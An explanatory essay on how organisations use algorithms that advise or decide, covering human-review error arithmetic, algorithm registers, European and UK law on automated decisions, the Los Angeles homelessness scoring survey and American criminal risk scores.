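# Algorithms that advise and algorithms that decide: how organisations shape, catch and miss automated errors

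## Decision support, decision automation and the work around them

Organisations use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, which patient a doctor should see first and whether a file on an office laptop is dangerous. Some of these programs only advise. A bank's software estimates how likely a customer is to repay, and an employee uses the estimate to decide whether to lend. Others act alone, such as a spam filter that removes a message from the inbox before anyone reads it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives both examples in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, and adds that many of the discrimination risks are similar in the two cases, because people may follow a computer's advice blindly.

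In *decision support*, an algorithm gives a score, alert or recommendation and a person makes the decision. In *decision automation*, the algorithm's output takes effect without a person judging the individual case. An *override* is a person's decision to depart from the algorithm's recommendation.

Either kind of program can make an *algorithmic error*, an output that is wrong by the standard the system exists to serve, such as a false alarm or a missed case. A *decision error* is a wrong final decision by the organisation, whether it began with the algorithm, its data or the people around it. One does not always lead to the other. A loan officer can make a sound decision by ignoring a mistaken score, or a wrong one by distrusting a correct score. Even when a system is fully automated, people still enter the data, act on the output and handle customers' complaints. The harm a faulty program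 does therefore depends a good deal on the organisation using it. Pääkkönen's *Bureaucratic routines and error management in algorithmic systems* uses *error management* to mean the ways an organisation recognises, understands and corrects such mistakes.

### From gathering information to acting on it

Many arrangements lie between a program that advises and one that decides, and a common way to classify them comes from research on how people work with machines. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. It defines automation as any system that does all or part of a task that a person used to do or could do. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, applies that definition to decision-support software.

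In the loan example, software can fetch the applicant's income and payment history, use them to estimate the probability of default, choose to refuse the loan, and send the letter. A bank can automate each step to a different degree. It might fully automate the fetching but leave the choice to a person.

The three researchers set out a ten-step scale for automating the choice itself. Near the bottom, the computer lists options and the person picks one. Further up, it proposes a single option and waits for approval. One step above that, the person has a limited time to object before the computer goes ahead. At the top, there is no human input. With the time-limited veto, a person can formally stop every decision, but if that person has forty other cases open and doesn't respond in time, the output takes effect without anyone having judged the case.

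Real tools also span the stages. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola, a program that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use to assess claims for welfare benefits. It is a business rule engine, software that applies written if-then rules. Its rules are the welfare laws themselves, and legal experts checked the coded version. Avola works through the conditions for eligibility, and the caseworker then makes the determination. This is decision support, although the software does most of the reasoning and the caseworker's part may be large or small depending on how the city organises the work.

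Ranking tools are hard to classify because the same tool can support a decision in one case and automate it in another. The Dutch healthcare inspectorate uses a decision tree to help prioritise new care providers for attention, according to the tool's entry in the national Algorithm Register, a public database in which Dutch government bodies describe their algorithms. A ranking of this kind advises inspectors about the providers near the top, but if a provider is so far down that no inspector gets to it, the ranking has in effect decided that it will receive no attention.

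### What the public registers count

There is no good count of how often organisations use each arrangement. The closest substitute is the growing set of public registers and inventories, which began with Amsterdam and Helsinki in September 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that a survey by the Global Partnership on AI had found 69 of them worldwide by 2024.

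US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The Dutch register held 1,424 entries in the spring of 2026. These came from more than 500 public bodies, according to the government's Digital Government site. Canada's first federal register, published in November 2025, lists 409 systems. The British register had roughly eighty records by 2025, according to Pi, Li and Singh's *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026).

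These figures are not directly comparable because they depend on who has to register and what counts as an algorithm. Peljto and her co-authors point out that the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act name linear and logistic regression as examples of things that are not AI. Many risk scores are just regressions. China's register, which covers companies, had 5,822 entries in November 2025, but the public part gives little beyond each product's name, category and purpose.

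The organisations also write the descriptions themselves. Pi and colleagues note that in Britain nobody reviews an entry before publication, and that a department faces no penalty for failing to register a tool and can go on using it.

None of these totals separates tools that advise from tools that decide. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, came closest to doing so. They read all 409 Canadian entries and found four types of system: those that retrieve or summarise information, those that predict, those that recommend or route cases, and those that automate clerical operations such as data entry. They put "a large share" in the information group but did not publish a count for each group. One recommending tool helps officers rule on employers' applications to hire foreign workers by highlighting the essential details. One predictive tool picks out unemployment-insurance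 cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. Some 86% of the systems are for internal use, so most are very different from a program that refuses somebody a benefit.

Departments wrote much more in these entries about technology and efficiency than about staff. Das and colleagues found that they rarely said how workers learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure. The Dutch city's entry for Avola is fuller and mentions the caseworker's discretion and the complaints procedure. But de Troya and colleagues brought together eight people from the city, civil-society groups and ombudsmen's offices to map the system, and the participants identified hazards that a reader could not have found from the register alone. These included people wrongly losing benefits and having no workable way to contest the decision.

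Some tools never reach a register. Peljto and colleagues report that the researcher Nieuwenhuizen found more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of the entries she studied included an assessment of fundamental rights. She also found a benefit in registration, because filling in the form made civil servants ask whether a system was justified at all. In Chile, nine public bodies told the Consejo para la Transparencia, the country's transparency council, that they were using automated or semi-automated decision systems, but six of them had no section for these systems on their transparency pages, according to the council's *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026). The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, keeps its own list of tools. It had 55 by August 2024, and 83.6% of them were discovered or properly understood only through freedom of information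 requests, according to Stuart's *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making*.

Organisations can also be wrong about whether their software advises or decides. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers who automate hiring are probably making solely automated decisions and do not realise it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A count of "decision support" based on these employers' own accounts would have been too high. An earlier study of the New South Wales public sector sorted tools into fully and partially automated, and found that fewer than half of the reported systems had any legal input at the design stage, Cyber Daily reported.

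### People, routines and rules

Software that looks fully automatic can rely on many people. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky spent 19 months inside a San Francisco start-up that ran an online marketplace for local services, and described it in *Working Algorithms* (2017). The company's engineers wanted to automate as much as possible. Contractors in the Philippines did what Shestakofsky called computational labour, which was information processing that the software could not yet do or that the engineers had not had time to program. Contractors in Las Vegas did what he called emotional labour, helping users by phone when the system confused or annoyed them. Each time the managers changed the company's goals, they rearranged the mix of software and people, and new human tasks appeared alongside the new code.

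That is one young firm spending investors' money, so its experience does not show how many jobs automation creates on balance. It is relevant to errors because the contractors were best placed to see the software go wrong and could also introduce mistakes of their own.

Organisational researchers call the patterns such work settles into *routines*. A routine is a repeated, recognisable pattern of linked actions carried out by several people in an organisation, a definition that follows Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland (2003). In hiring, for example, one person sifts the applications, another holds the interviews, and a manager signs the contract. Feldman and Pentland's main claim was that people change routines as they carry them out. An interviewer who meets an odd but promising candidate can ask the manager for an exception, and after a few such exceptions the routine itself may change.

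A running program has no such flexibility. Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein (2019) pointed this out when they compared algorithms with "street-level" officials such as police officers and social workers, who fit general rules to particular people. *Irreflexivity* is an algorithm's inability, while running, to take account of relevant facts that its rules or model did not provide for. Pääkkönen gives the example of the Stanford hospital whose vaccine-allocation rule, early in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, put senior doctors ahead of staff who spent their days with patients, because nobody had designed the rule to count time spent with patients. A person handing out the doses could have noticed the problem, but the rule could be corrected only afterwards, once somebody had noticed and rewritten it.

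One response is *envelopment*, which means limiting an AI system's inputs, tasks and outputs so that it works only where its behaviour is acceptable. Another is to have a person review its outputs, but reviewers can show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to overlook a problem the system failed to flag, when other evidence should have prompted doubt. For example, a bank clerk might refuse a loan because of a low score even though the payslips on the desk prove that the score is based on somebody else's debts. Laziness is part of the explanation, but Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that reviewers may also lack the time, context or skill to judge the case afresh, and that they can follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

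Staff can also err in the other direction, by working around a tool that managers believe they are using. The sociologist Angèle Christin documented *decoupling*, a gap between the official use of a tool and what people do with it, in American courts.

### The arithmetic of review

A little algebra shows how good the person has to be. Take a yes-or-no decision, so that overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer and overriding a right one always gives the wrong answer. Let the algorithm err at rate *e*. Reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors, and they wrongly override a share *o* of its correct outputs. The errors that remain are the ones the reviewers missed plus the ones they added:

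final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Suppose the algorithm is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers wrongly change 5% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the algorithm produces 1,000 errors and 9,000 correct outputs. Reviewers who catch half the errors leave 500 and add 450, for a final error rate of 9.5%, which is a lot of work for an improvement of half a percentage point. Reviewers who catch only a fifth leave 800 and add the same 450, raising the rate to 12.5%, which is worse than using the algorithm without review.

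Review reduces errors only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*o*, which in this example means catching more than 45% of the errors. The required catch rate rises as the algorithm improves. At an error rate of 2%, the algorithm makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases, while a reviewer who still needlessly overrides 5% of correct outputs spoils 490 of them, so review would add errors even if the reviewer caught all 200 mistakes.

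The two habits also tend to occur together. Telling staff to override more often will raise both the number of errors they catch and the number of good outputs they throw out. In the limiting case, where a reviewer overrides one output in five at random, *c* and *o* are both 20%, and an algorithm with a 10% error rate becomes a process with a 26% error rate. To reduce errors, reviewers need to be able to tell good outputs from bad.

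Choosing which cases people see can do some of the same work. Imagine that the algorithm marks 2,000 of its 10,000 outputs as uncertain and that 600 of the 1,000 errors are among them. Let the weak reviewers, the ones who catch a fifth, look at those cases and nothing else. They fix 120 errors and spoil 70 correct outputs, so the total falls to 950. That is the 9.5% that the stronger reviewers reached by going through the whole pile. (It assumes that people do no worse on the uncertain cases than on the others, which may be generous, since cases that are hard for software are sometimes hard for everybody.)

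The formula weights all errors equally, but some are usually worse than others. An organisation that regards one wrongful refusal as worse than several wrongful approvals could reasonably accept a higher overall error rate to reduce wrongful refusals. It would then need a separate calculation for each kind of error.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people working with an algorithm often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments and found this result on average, although people with AI did better than people alone. The losses appeared in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Meyer describes the same pattern in earlier work on aided decisions, and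 cites a study in which less knowledgeable users with an algorithm's help did worse than the algorithm alone, while experts gained little from it.

The experiments in that meta-analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and the systems they tested are now several generations old. Stronger models would lower *e*, making it harder for a reviewer to improve the results unless the remaining errors were also easier to spot.

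More importantly, laboratory studies leave out the organisation. Participants typically judge one case after another on a screen, with no backlog, no manager counting overrides, no colleague who remembers the family and nobody ringing up to complain. All of these can change *c* and *o*. Field studies are scarce. Meyer cites a review that identified 1,836 papers on computerised decision support in hospitals, nine of which dealt with the cost of putting a system in place. Another review he cites found that clinicians used the support available to them only 34.2% of the time. An experiment that shows every participant the algorithm's advice cannot capture this low use.

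### Where the law draws the line

European law has long distinguished assisted from automated decisions. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) traces the distinction to a French data-protection act of 1978, which prohibited automated court decisions and restricted other automated decisions with legal effect. The European Union adopted the idea in its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Lawyers sometimes called it the Kafka provision, and it was rarely used.

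Its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. A bank might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee give the final approval.

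SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman to whom a lender then refused credit. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender responsible for the decision would not have the details of the calculation, and the agency that had them would not be responsible for any decision. Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on how much weight it carries in practice, whatever the company calls its tool.

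Britain has since loosened its rules on solely automated decisions, but it still treats them differently from decisions with meaningful human involvement. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows solely automated decisions by default and keeps the old prohibition only for those that use specially sensitive data. In exchange, the Act's safeguards, which have applied since 5 February 2026, require that people receive information about a significant automated decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards don't cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if an AI system strongly influenced it. Critics of the Act say this gives organisations an incentive to add a token reviewer, which may let them skip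 the safeguards altogether.

Much therefore depends on the definition of "meaningful", which the Act gives ministers the power to develop further. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", its members wrote. Crick (2026) adds in *Human rights in the loop* that reviewers also need permission to act on a contrary view, and the practical power to do so in the time available. By that standard, a clerk who has ninety seconds per file and a target for agreeing with the software is not meaningfully involved. The people affected by decisions also need to know their rights, but nearly two in five people in a Dutch survey did not know that they could ask for human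 intervention, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*.

Some governments cover both decision support and decision automation, so that not everything depends on the distinction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that Canada's directive on automated decision-making covers systems that assist human judgement as well as systems that replace it, and that it requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest levels of impact. The Chilean council's definition also covers any system that helps, supports or replaces an official's decision.

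Huq looks for a remedy in an older English case, Tameside. In 1976 the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had ordered a council to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools. He believed that the council could not select grammar-school pupils in time because the teachers might refuse to help, but he had never established whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock held that an official must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation should therefore examine not only the case but also whether the tool suits the purpose and how reliable it is. The more weight the recommendation carries, the more the official should inquire.

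This could achieve only so much, because courts largely let the authority decide how far to inquire and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that such a lenient standard is enough for AI. Huq thinks the standard can be adapted, since information about a tool's reliability becomes central once an official relies heavily on it. Officials have reason to ask in any case, because without some idea of the algorithm's error rate they cannot know whether reviewing its output is worth the time.

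In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that most of them ask people to do things that, on the evidence, people cannot do reliably. He also worries that such oversight legitimises tools that should never have gone into service. A government can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person then takes the blame when things go wrong.

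The objection is strong against a rule that simply requires a human somewhere in the process, but weaker against one that requires evidence that the oversight works. Green himself proposed that agencies should have to show such evidence before they adopt an algorithm, and it can be obtained. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which staff decided, with an algorithm's help, which reports to investigate. Their decisions produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status in who was investigated than the researchers calculated for a rule that followed the algorithm alone. The algorithm-only result is a simulation, however, and the corresponding difference in health disparities was not statistically significant.

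That result may not hold at an agency where reviewers have less time or authority, so each organisation would have to measure its own reviewers. This is not especially difficult. It can give staff old cases whose correct outcome is now known, some with right outputs from the algorithm and some with wrong ones, and count how many of each they override, which gives *c* and *o*. If staff catch too few errors, the organisation can give them more time, better information or the authority to overrule the algorithm, and then measure again.

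## Housing scores for homeless people in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County has far more homeless people than subsidised homes, and for about a decade it used a points survey to help decide who should get one. The survey was part of the *coordinated entry system*, through which charities and public agencies assess homeless people and refer them to housing. Before the system existed, applicants faced a confusing set of separate waiting lists, and service providers competed for the few rooms available. A charity and a business group launched the system in 2013, promising to house 100 people from the Skid Row district in 100 days. In less than four years it became the entry point for nearly all the county's homeless services. Virginia Eubanks studied the system for her book *Automating Inequality*, and *High-Tech Homelessness* (American Scientist, 2018) is an extract from the book.

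### From the survey to a flat

An outreach worker or shelter employee reads each homeless applicant a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). It asks about their housing history, health, drug use and sexual activity, and whether anyone has assaulted them. Applicants also give their Social Security number and say where staff can find them at different times of day.

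The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023) explains how the survey is scored. It has 16 components, each worth one point or none, and adults of 60 or over get an extra point, so totals run from 0 to 17 and can be worked out by hand. A component can cover several questions. For "Risk of Harm", the interviewer asks whether the person has been attacked since becoming homeless, and whether they have threatened or tried to harm themselves or anyone else in the past year. A yes to either question earns the point, so someone who has been attacked a dozen times gets the same single point as someone who made one threat.

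Ray's total puts him in one of three groups. If he scores 0 to 3, the system offers him no housing help. If he scores 4 to 7, he can be assessed for rapid rehousing, a temporary rent subsidy with some help from a caseworker. If he scores 8 or above, he can be assessed for permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with support services attached.

Housing providers report their vacancies. In Eubanks's account, a second algorithm then looks for the highest scorer who meets the conditions for each flat. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes a more manual process. In each of the county's eight service areas, a few employees called matchers paired people with vacancies one at a time. They considered the score, what the caseworker had told them and the flat's eligibility rules, since some funders pay only for veterans or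 people with HIV.

After a match, a caseworker known as a housing navigator has about three weeks to help Ray gather a birth certificate, photo identification, proof of income and other papers. The city's housing authority then interviews him, checks the documents and approves or refuses the application. If it refuses, the system searches for someone else. If Ray instead gets a voucher for a private flat, he must use it within six months or start again.

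Staff surveyed 31,124 people between 2014 and 2017, and the system connected 9,627 of them with housing or "housing-related resources". Eubanks points out that these resources could be a few hundred dollars towards a deposit, so the figure does not show how many people got a home.

### Errors before and after the score

When The Markup recalculated the totals of almost 140,000 surveys from the recorded answers, 98.9% matched the original totals. The larger errors came from the answers themselves and from how people used the totals.

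Pääkkönen reports Eubanks's finding that some agencies interviewed applicants in formal surroundings, while others interviewed them in overnight shelters, where applicants knew the staff and told them more. The same person could score low at one agency and high at another. Ray might score 6 with a stranger. With a shelter worker he has known for three months, he might also mention his drinking, a mental illness and a beating. Each adds a point, so his score rises to 9 and he moves from the class for temporary help to the class for a permanent home, although his needs are the same.

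He had reason to be guarded the first time. Applicants who ask for the full privacy notice learn that their information may go to 168 organisations, including the Los Angeles police.

Case workers in the city's homeless services knew about the problem. They told Naveena Karusala and colleagues (2019) that the accuracy of a score was "actually dependent on building rapport", which took time. In a 2020 survey of 45 service providers, more than two-thirds named the sensitivity of the triage tool's questions as a serious challenge, and 52% named clients' trust. The results appear in CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), the report of a three-year project to study and revise the tool.

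The Markup also noticed a jump in the number of people between a score of 7 and a score of 8, where eligibility for permanent housing begins. It did not investigate why. Perhaps some interviewers recorded answers that added the missing point for clients they thought needed a flat. If so, they were overriding the algorithm by changing its inputs, and a count of overrides would not have included these cases.

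The areas also used the scores differently, so a score of 15 could help Ray or count against him, depending on where he applied. Eubanks found that in some areas a high score more or less meant that the applicant got housing. In others, staff took it as evidence that the person could not live independently and turned them down. Elsewhere, high scorers got vouchers, which many landlords would not accept. Westside Today's *Less than 6 percent of LA's housing vouchers resulted in permanent housing* (2023) reports that by July 2022, only 6% of 3,365 federal vouchers had led to somebody moving into permanent housing.

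It is hard to tell how common the second reading was. Across the county, high scores helped on average. The Markup found that fewer than 9% of adults who scored 11 were listed as matched to permanent housing and waiting to move in, compared with more than 33% of those who scored 17. But these figures show only people's latest status, and a county average could hide an area that favoured people with lower scores.

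Case workers also disagreed about how far to believe the score. Some whom Karusala and colleagues interviewed treated it as the truth about a person's need, while others disputed it because they knew the person well. They argued over hard cases in meetings called case conferences, but those who had known an applicant for a long time struggled to pass on what they knew to the staff who handled admissions. Applicants could also be left without an explanation. A woman named Jones told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that she kept asking her case manager why she had scored too low for housing, and that he didn't know.

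### Why coordination failed

Pääkkönen (2021) uses these findings to examine what irreflexivity can and cannot explain. Irreflexivity explains some of the errors. The system concentrated on chronically homeless people, so someone with a real need that the survey did not count would score low, and the program had no way of detecting this.

Even if everybody accepted the survey's criteria, Ray would still score 6 at one agency and 9 at another, and some people who qualified under the system's own rules would still be refused. Rigid scoring cannot fully explain this, because it treated every form alike. Pääkkönen looks instead at the routines before and after scoring. Agencies interviewed people in different ways, so the scores partly measured differences between agencies. Admission was a separate routine, so even if every agency had interviewed people identically, two areas could still have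 made opposite decisions about people who scored 15.

On this account, irreflexivity causes harm when organisations fail to coordinate the routines that supply an algorithm's data with the routines that use its output.

Pääkkönen explains why coordination is difficult by drawing on Waldemar Kremser and Georg Schreyögg (2016), who argue that related routines tend to grow into clusters and adapt to one another over time. People within a cluster can do their own part without knowing how colleagues do theirs, which makes complicated work efficient. But it also means that little information travels and that the cluster copes badly with changes outside its own area of work. A shelter team may interview people very well, for example, and have no idea what a distant admissions office does with the results. Established clusters also resist change, because altering one routine disrupts the others that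 have adapted to it.

Staff may also disagree about what a correct decision is. An organisation can test its reviewers on old cases only if it knows the right answers. If a worker in Los Angeles had argued for housing Ray despite a low score, she would have thought she was correcting an error, while a colleague who trusted the score would have thought she was making one. The algorithm's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate mean little until someone decides what the score should measure.

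Case conferences can resolve individual disputes, but Pääkkönen, following Eubanks, thinks aligning whole areas of the city would probably take direction from the top and a lot of money.

The argument is persuasive about the inconsistencies, but it relies on other people's fieldwork, and Pääkkönen acknowledges that it needs empirical testing. The term "coordination failure" is also so broad that almost any inconsistent result can be made to fit it afterwards, so simpler explanations are worth checking.

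### Bad criteria or too few homes

One simpler explanation, supported by strong evidence, is that the survey measured the wrong things. The CESTTRR researchers asked homeless people, service providers and officials to help define vulnerability, and settled on events that appear in county records, such as jail, hospitalisation, psychiatric holds and death. The survey was not much better than a random guess at predicting these events. It was also biased against Black and Latino clients, who generally scored lower than White clients even when they were more likely to come to harm.

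The poor predictions could come from bad questions, or people may have answered good questions guardedly. The Markup found that, on every component, Black adults were less likely than White adults to get the point, with the largest gap on substance use (24% against 35%). Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in drug use, but Black applicants may also have had more to fear from telling an official about drugs.

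The researchers revised the survey by dropping some items and giving the rest new weights. The 19-item version raised their measure of accuracy by 11%, and cut their measure of bias from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black clients and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino clients. Since nobody had to answer more frankly, the improvement must have come from better criteria. Pääkkönen sets the criteria aside to make his point about routines, but these results suggest that the criteria mattered more than his article conveys. Still, better weights could not have made two admissions offices interpret a high score in the same way.

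It is less clear whether the racial bias affected the final decisions. A spokesman for the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), the joint city and county agency that ran the system, told The Markup that researchers had not found it in housing placements. The Markup could not check this because its data lacked a full history of placements. Johnston and colleagues report that an official committee had found Black clients receiving permanent supportive housing at rates equal to or higher than those of other groups, although they returned to homelessness much more often. People later in the process may have compensated for the biased scores, or the eligibility rules may have done so by accident. Equal rates would still be too low if Black applicants were in greater need to begin with.

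The other simple explanation is scarcity. Gary Blasi, a retired law professor and advocate for homeless people, told Eubanks that homelessness was "a carpentry problem". Johnston and colleagues put the number of homeless people in Los Angeles in early 2024 at 75,312. The housing system had 22,266 permanent units, most of them already occupied. Even a perfect survey, used the same way everywhere, would have left most applicants without a home.

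The housing shortage is surely the main reason most applicants got nothing. It also explains why errors in the score did so much harm, since the difference between a 6 and a 9 would hardly matter if there were a flat for everybody. But the shortage cannot explain why Ray's score depends on who interviews him, and it does not easily explain why flats stood empty. According to a Los Angeles City Council (2025) motion, flats often sat vacant because the high scorers eligible for them were still waiting for documents, while lower scorers who were ready to move in did not qualify.

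If that is right, some people stayed homeless because one routine selected them and another could not get their papers ready in time, which is the kind of failure Pääkkönen describes. But the motion included no vacancy figures, and it also objected that the city had no direct say in who got the flats it paid for. A council committee approved the motion's request for the agencies' data in December 2025, according to Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025).

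### What to standardise

If poor coordination causes errors, one possible remedy is to make everyone work in the same way. Pääkkönen finds support for this in Charles Perrow's theory of technological accidents. The theory implies that where processes are fairly simple but tightly connected, so that people have little chance to step in, the work around them should be highly standardised.

Nicholas Berente and colleagues (2016) reached a different conclusion from their study of an organisation-wide information system at NASA. According to Pääkkönen, the organisation stayed stable because staff adapted their local routines to cope with the system's defects. Forcing every routine to match the software's design would have removed this source of stability. Pääkkönen leaves open when each approach is right, and suggests testing whether Perrow's prediction holds in public agencies.

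In Los Angeles, the case for standardising practice probably differs from step to step. Matching compares scores from many agencies, and the person doing it cannot see that one agency's 9 is another's 6. Agencies therefore need to agree on what a score means and what should follow from it. In interviews, though, making every interviewer rush through the questions at a first meeting might produce more consistent scores only because the people interviewed were all holding back. Even the ranking would be reliable only if they all held back equally, which is unlikely.

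The CESTTRR researchers recommended standardising the conditions for trust while leaving some of the conversation to the interviewer. Staff should not give the survey at intake or at a first meeting, and should give it in private where possible. They should ask whether the client would prefer another interviewer, and offer a break after difficult questions. They should read the questions word for word until they are comfortable enough to make small changes. In a pilot, 18 case managers and 49 clients responded well. The pilot tested whether people found the changes acceptable, so it doesn't show whether two interviewers would now give the same person the same score. Waiting for trust also takes staff time, and someone who meets a new outreach worker every week may wait a long time for an assessment.

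Rules are unlikely to remove discretion altogether. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) uses the Los Angeles system as one of its cases and borrows an idea from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state monopoly where rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them considerable power over how and when repairs happened. A strict cut-off at 8 points could have a similar effect in Los Angeles, because it matters a great deal whether an interviewer hears a hesitant answer as a yes.

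### What has changed since

OrgCode, the consultancy behind the VI-SPDAT, announced in December 2020 that communities should phase out the survey, partly because people weren't administering it the way OrgCode had intended.

Los Angeles first changed how it used the score. The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) required adults to have a score of at least 8 or a recommendation from a case conference, to be enrolled in a participating programme, and to have identity papers on file. Among people who met these conditions, priority depended on how long they had been homeless or enrolled, or on a case conference. Someone with 17 points no longer went ahead of someone with 9 because of the score. Errors among high scorers therefore mattered much less, but a one-point error at the threshold could still exclude someone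 unless a case conference recommended them.

LAHSA then took over matching for permanent supportive housing from the eight areas in July 2024. Pääkkönen had expected this kind of central direction to be necessary, and the change should make it harder for two areas to treat the same score in opposite ways.

Los Angeles next began replacing the survey itself with the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT), which grew out of the CESTTRR work and has 19 questions instead of 35 (Los Angeles County, 2025). LAHSA planned to train providers during 2025, and each would switch once trained. The training covers the work before and after scoring: building rapport before the assessment, entering the data accurately and understanding how the score affects priority. LAHSA also planned to evaluate whether the new scores are fairer. By April 2026, a notice for the Los Angeles County Department of Homeless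 Services & Housing's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) said that LA HAT "replaces" the old survey for adults.

The researchers had advised against any cut-off because groups can have different average scores even on an unbiased survey. According to the council's motion, Los Angeles still had a cut-off in July 2025 but had recently lowered it.

Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who shape homelessness policy in Los Angeles and found them open to an AI matching tool if people made the decisions alongside it. The researchers presented two versions of a tool that assigns each applicant to a queue for one kind of help, with the aim of maximising the number who leave homelessness. One version gave racial groups equal rates of supportive housing, and the other gave them equal rates of successfully leaving homelessness. A policy is very unlikely to achieve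 both, so people would still have to agree on what counts as a correct decision before they could measure how often the tool was wrong.

The organisations around the survey are changing too. United Way of Greater Los Angeles' *Key Takeaways from the Homeless Sector Virtual Town Hall* reports that LAHSA's budget cuts have affected regional coordination of the entry system. This is a concern if poor coordination was a large part of the problem. In June 2026 the federal housing department announced that it was suspending all funding to LAHSA, according to the agency's *Impacts of Federal Funding Cuts to the Los Angeles Homeless Services System* (2026).

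On 26 October 2026, the regional homelessness body voted to move both the entry system and its database from LAHSA to the county, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026). The city had wanted to run them itself, but supported the vote after agreeing with the county on data sharing and housing priorities. Kimberly Farnham, a city housing official, said the city also needed to check regularly that the data were accurate and that staff were entering them well.

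## Risk scores in American criminal courts

A criminal risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. American courts use these scores at two main stages. A judge may consult one before trial, when deciding whether a newly arrested person can go home and on what terms, or after a conviction, when choosing between prison and a milder sentence. In both cases the judge makes the decision and is usually free to give the score no weight, unlike the staff who matched homeless people with flats in Los Angeles, who had to work within the survey's cut-offs.

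### How a score reaches the judge

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid researchers to develop the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a well-known pretrial tool. The PSA uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A second formula combines these with state law and local policy to recommend terms of release.

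*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in Dane County, Wisconsin. The recommendation goes to a court commissioner, the judicial officer who runs a defendant's first hearing. The commissioner can set a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing, or cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before leaving jail.

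Kentucky used a points system that anyone could add up by hand. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, reproduces the version in force from March 2011 to July 2013. Each "yes" answer earned points, and serious factors earned more. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed in 1998, has about 137 variables, including criminal record, employment, family and personal attitudes, according to *Why Organization Matters in "Algorithmic Discrimination"* (Schwarting and Ulbricht, 2022). Defendants fill in part of the questionnaire themselves, and it includes a "lie scale" to detect answers meant to please. Scores of 1 to 4 indicate low risk, 5 to 7 moderate and 8 to 10 high. Northpointe keeps the calculation secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider the score in sentencing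 but do not have to.

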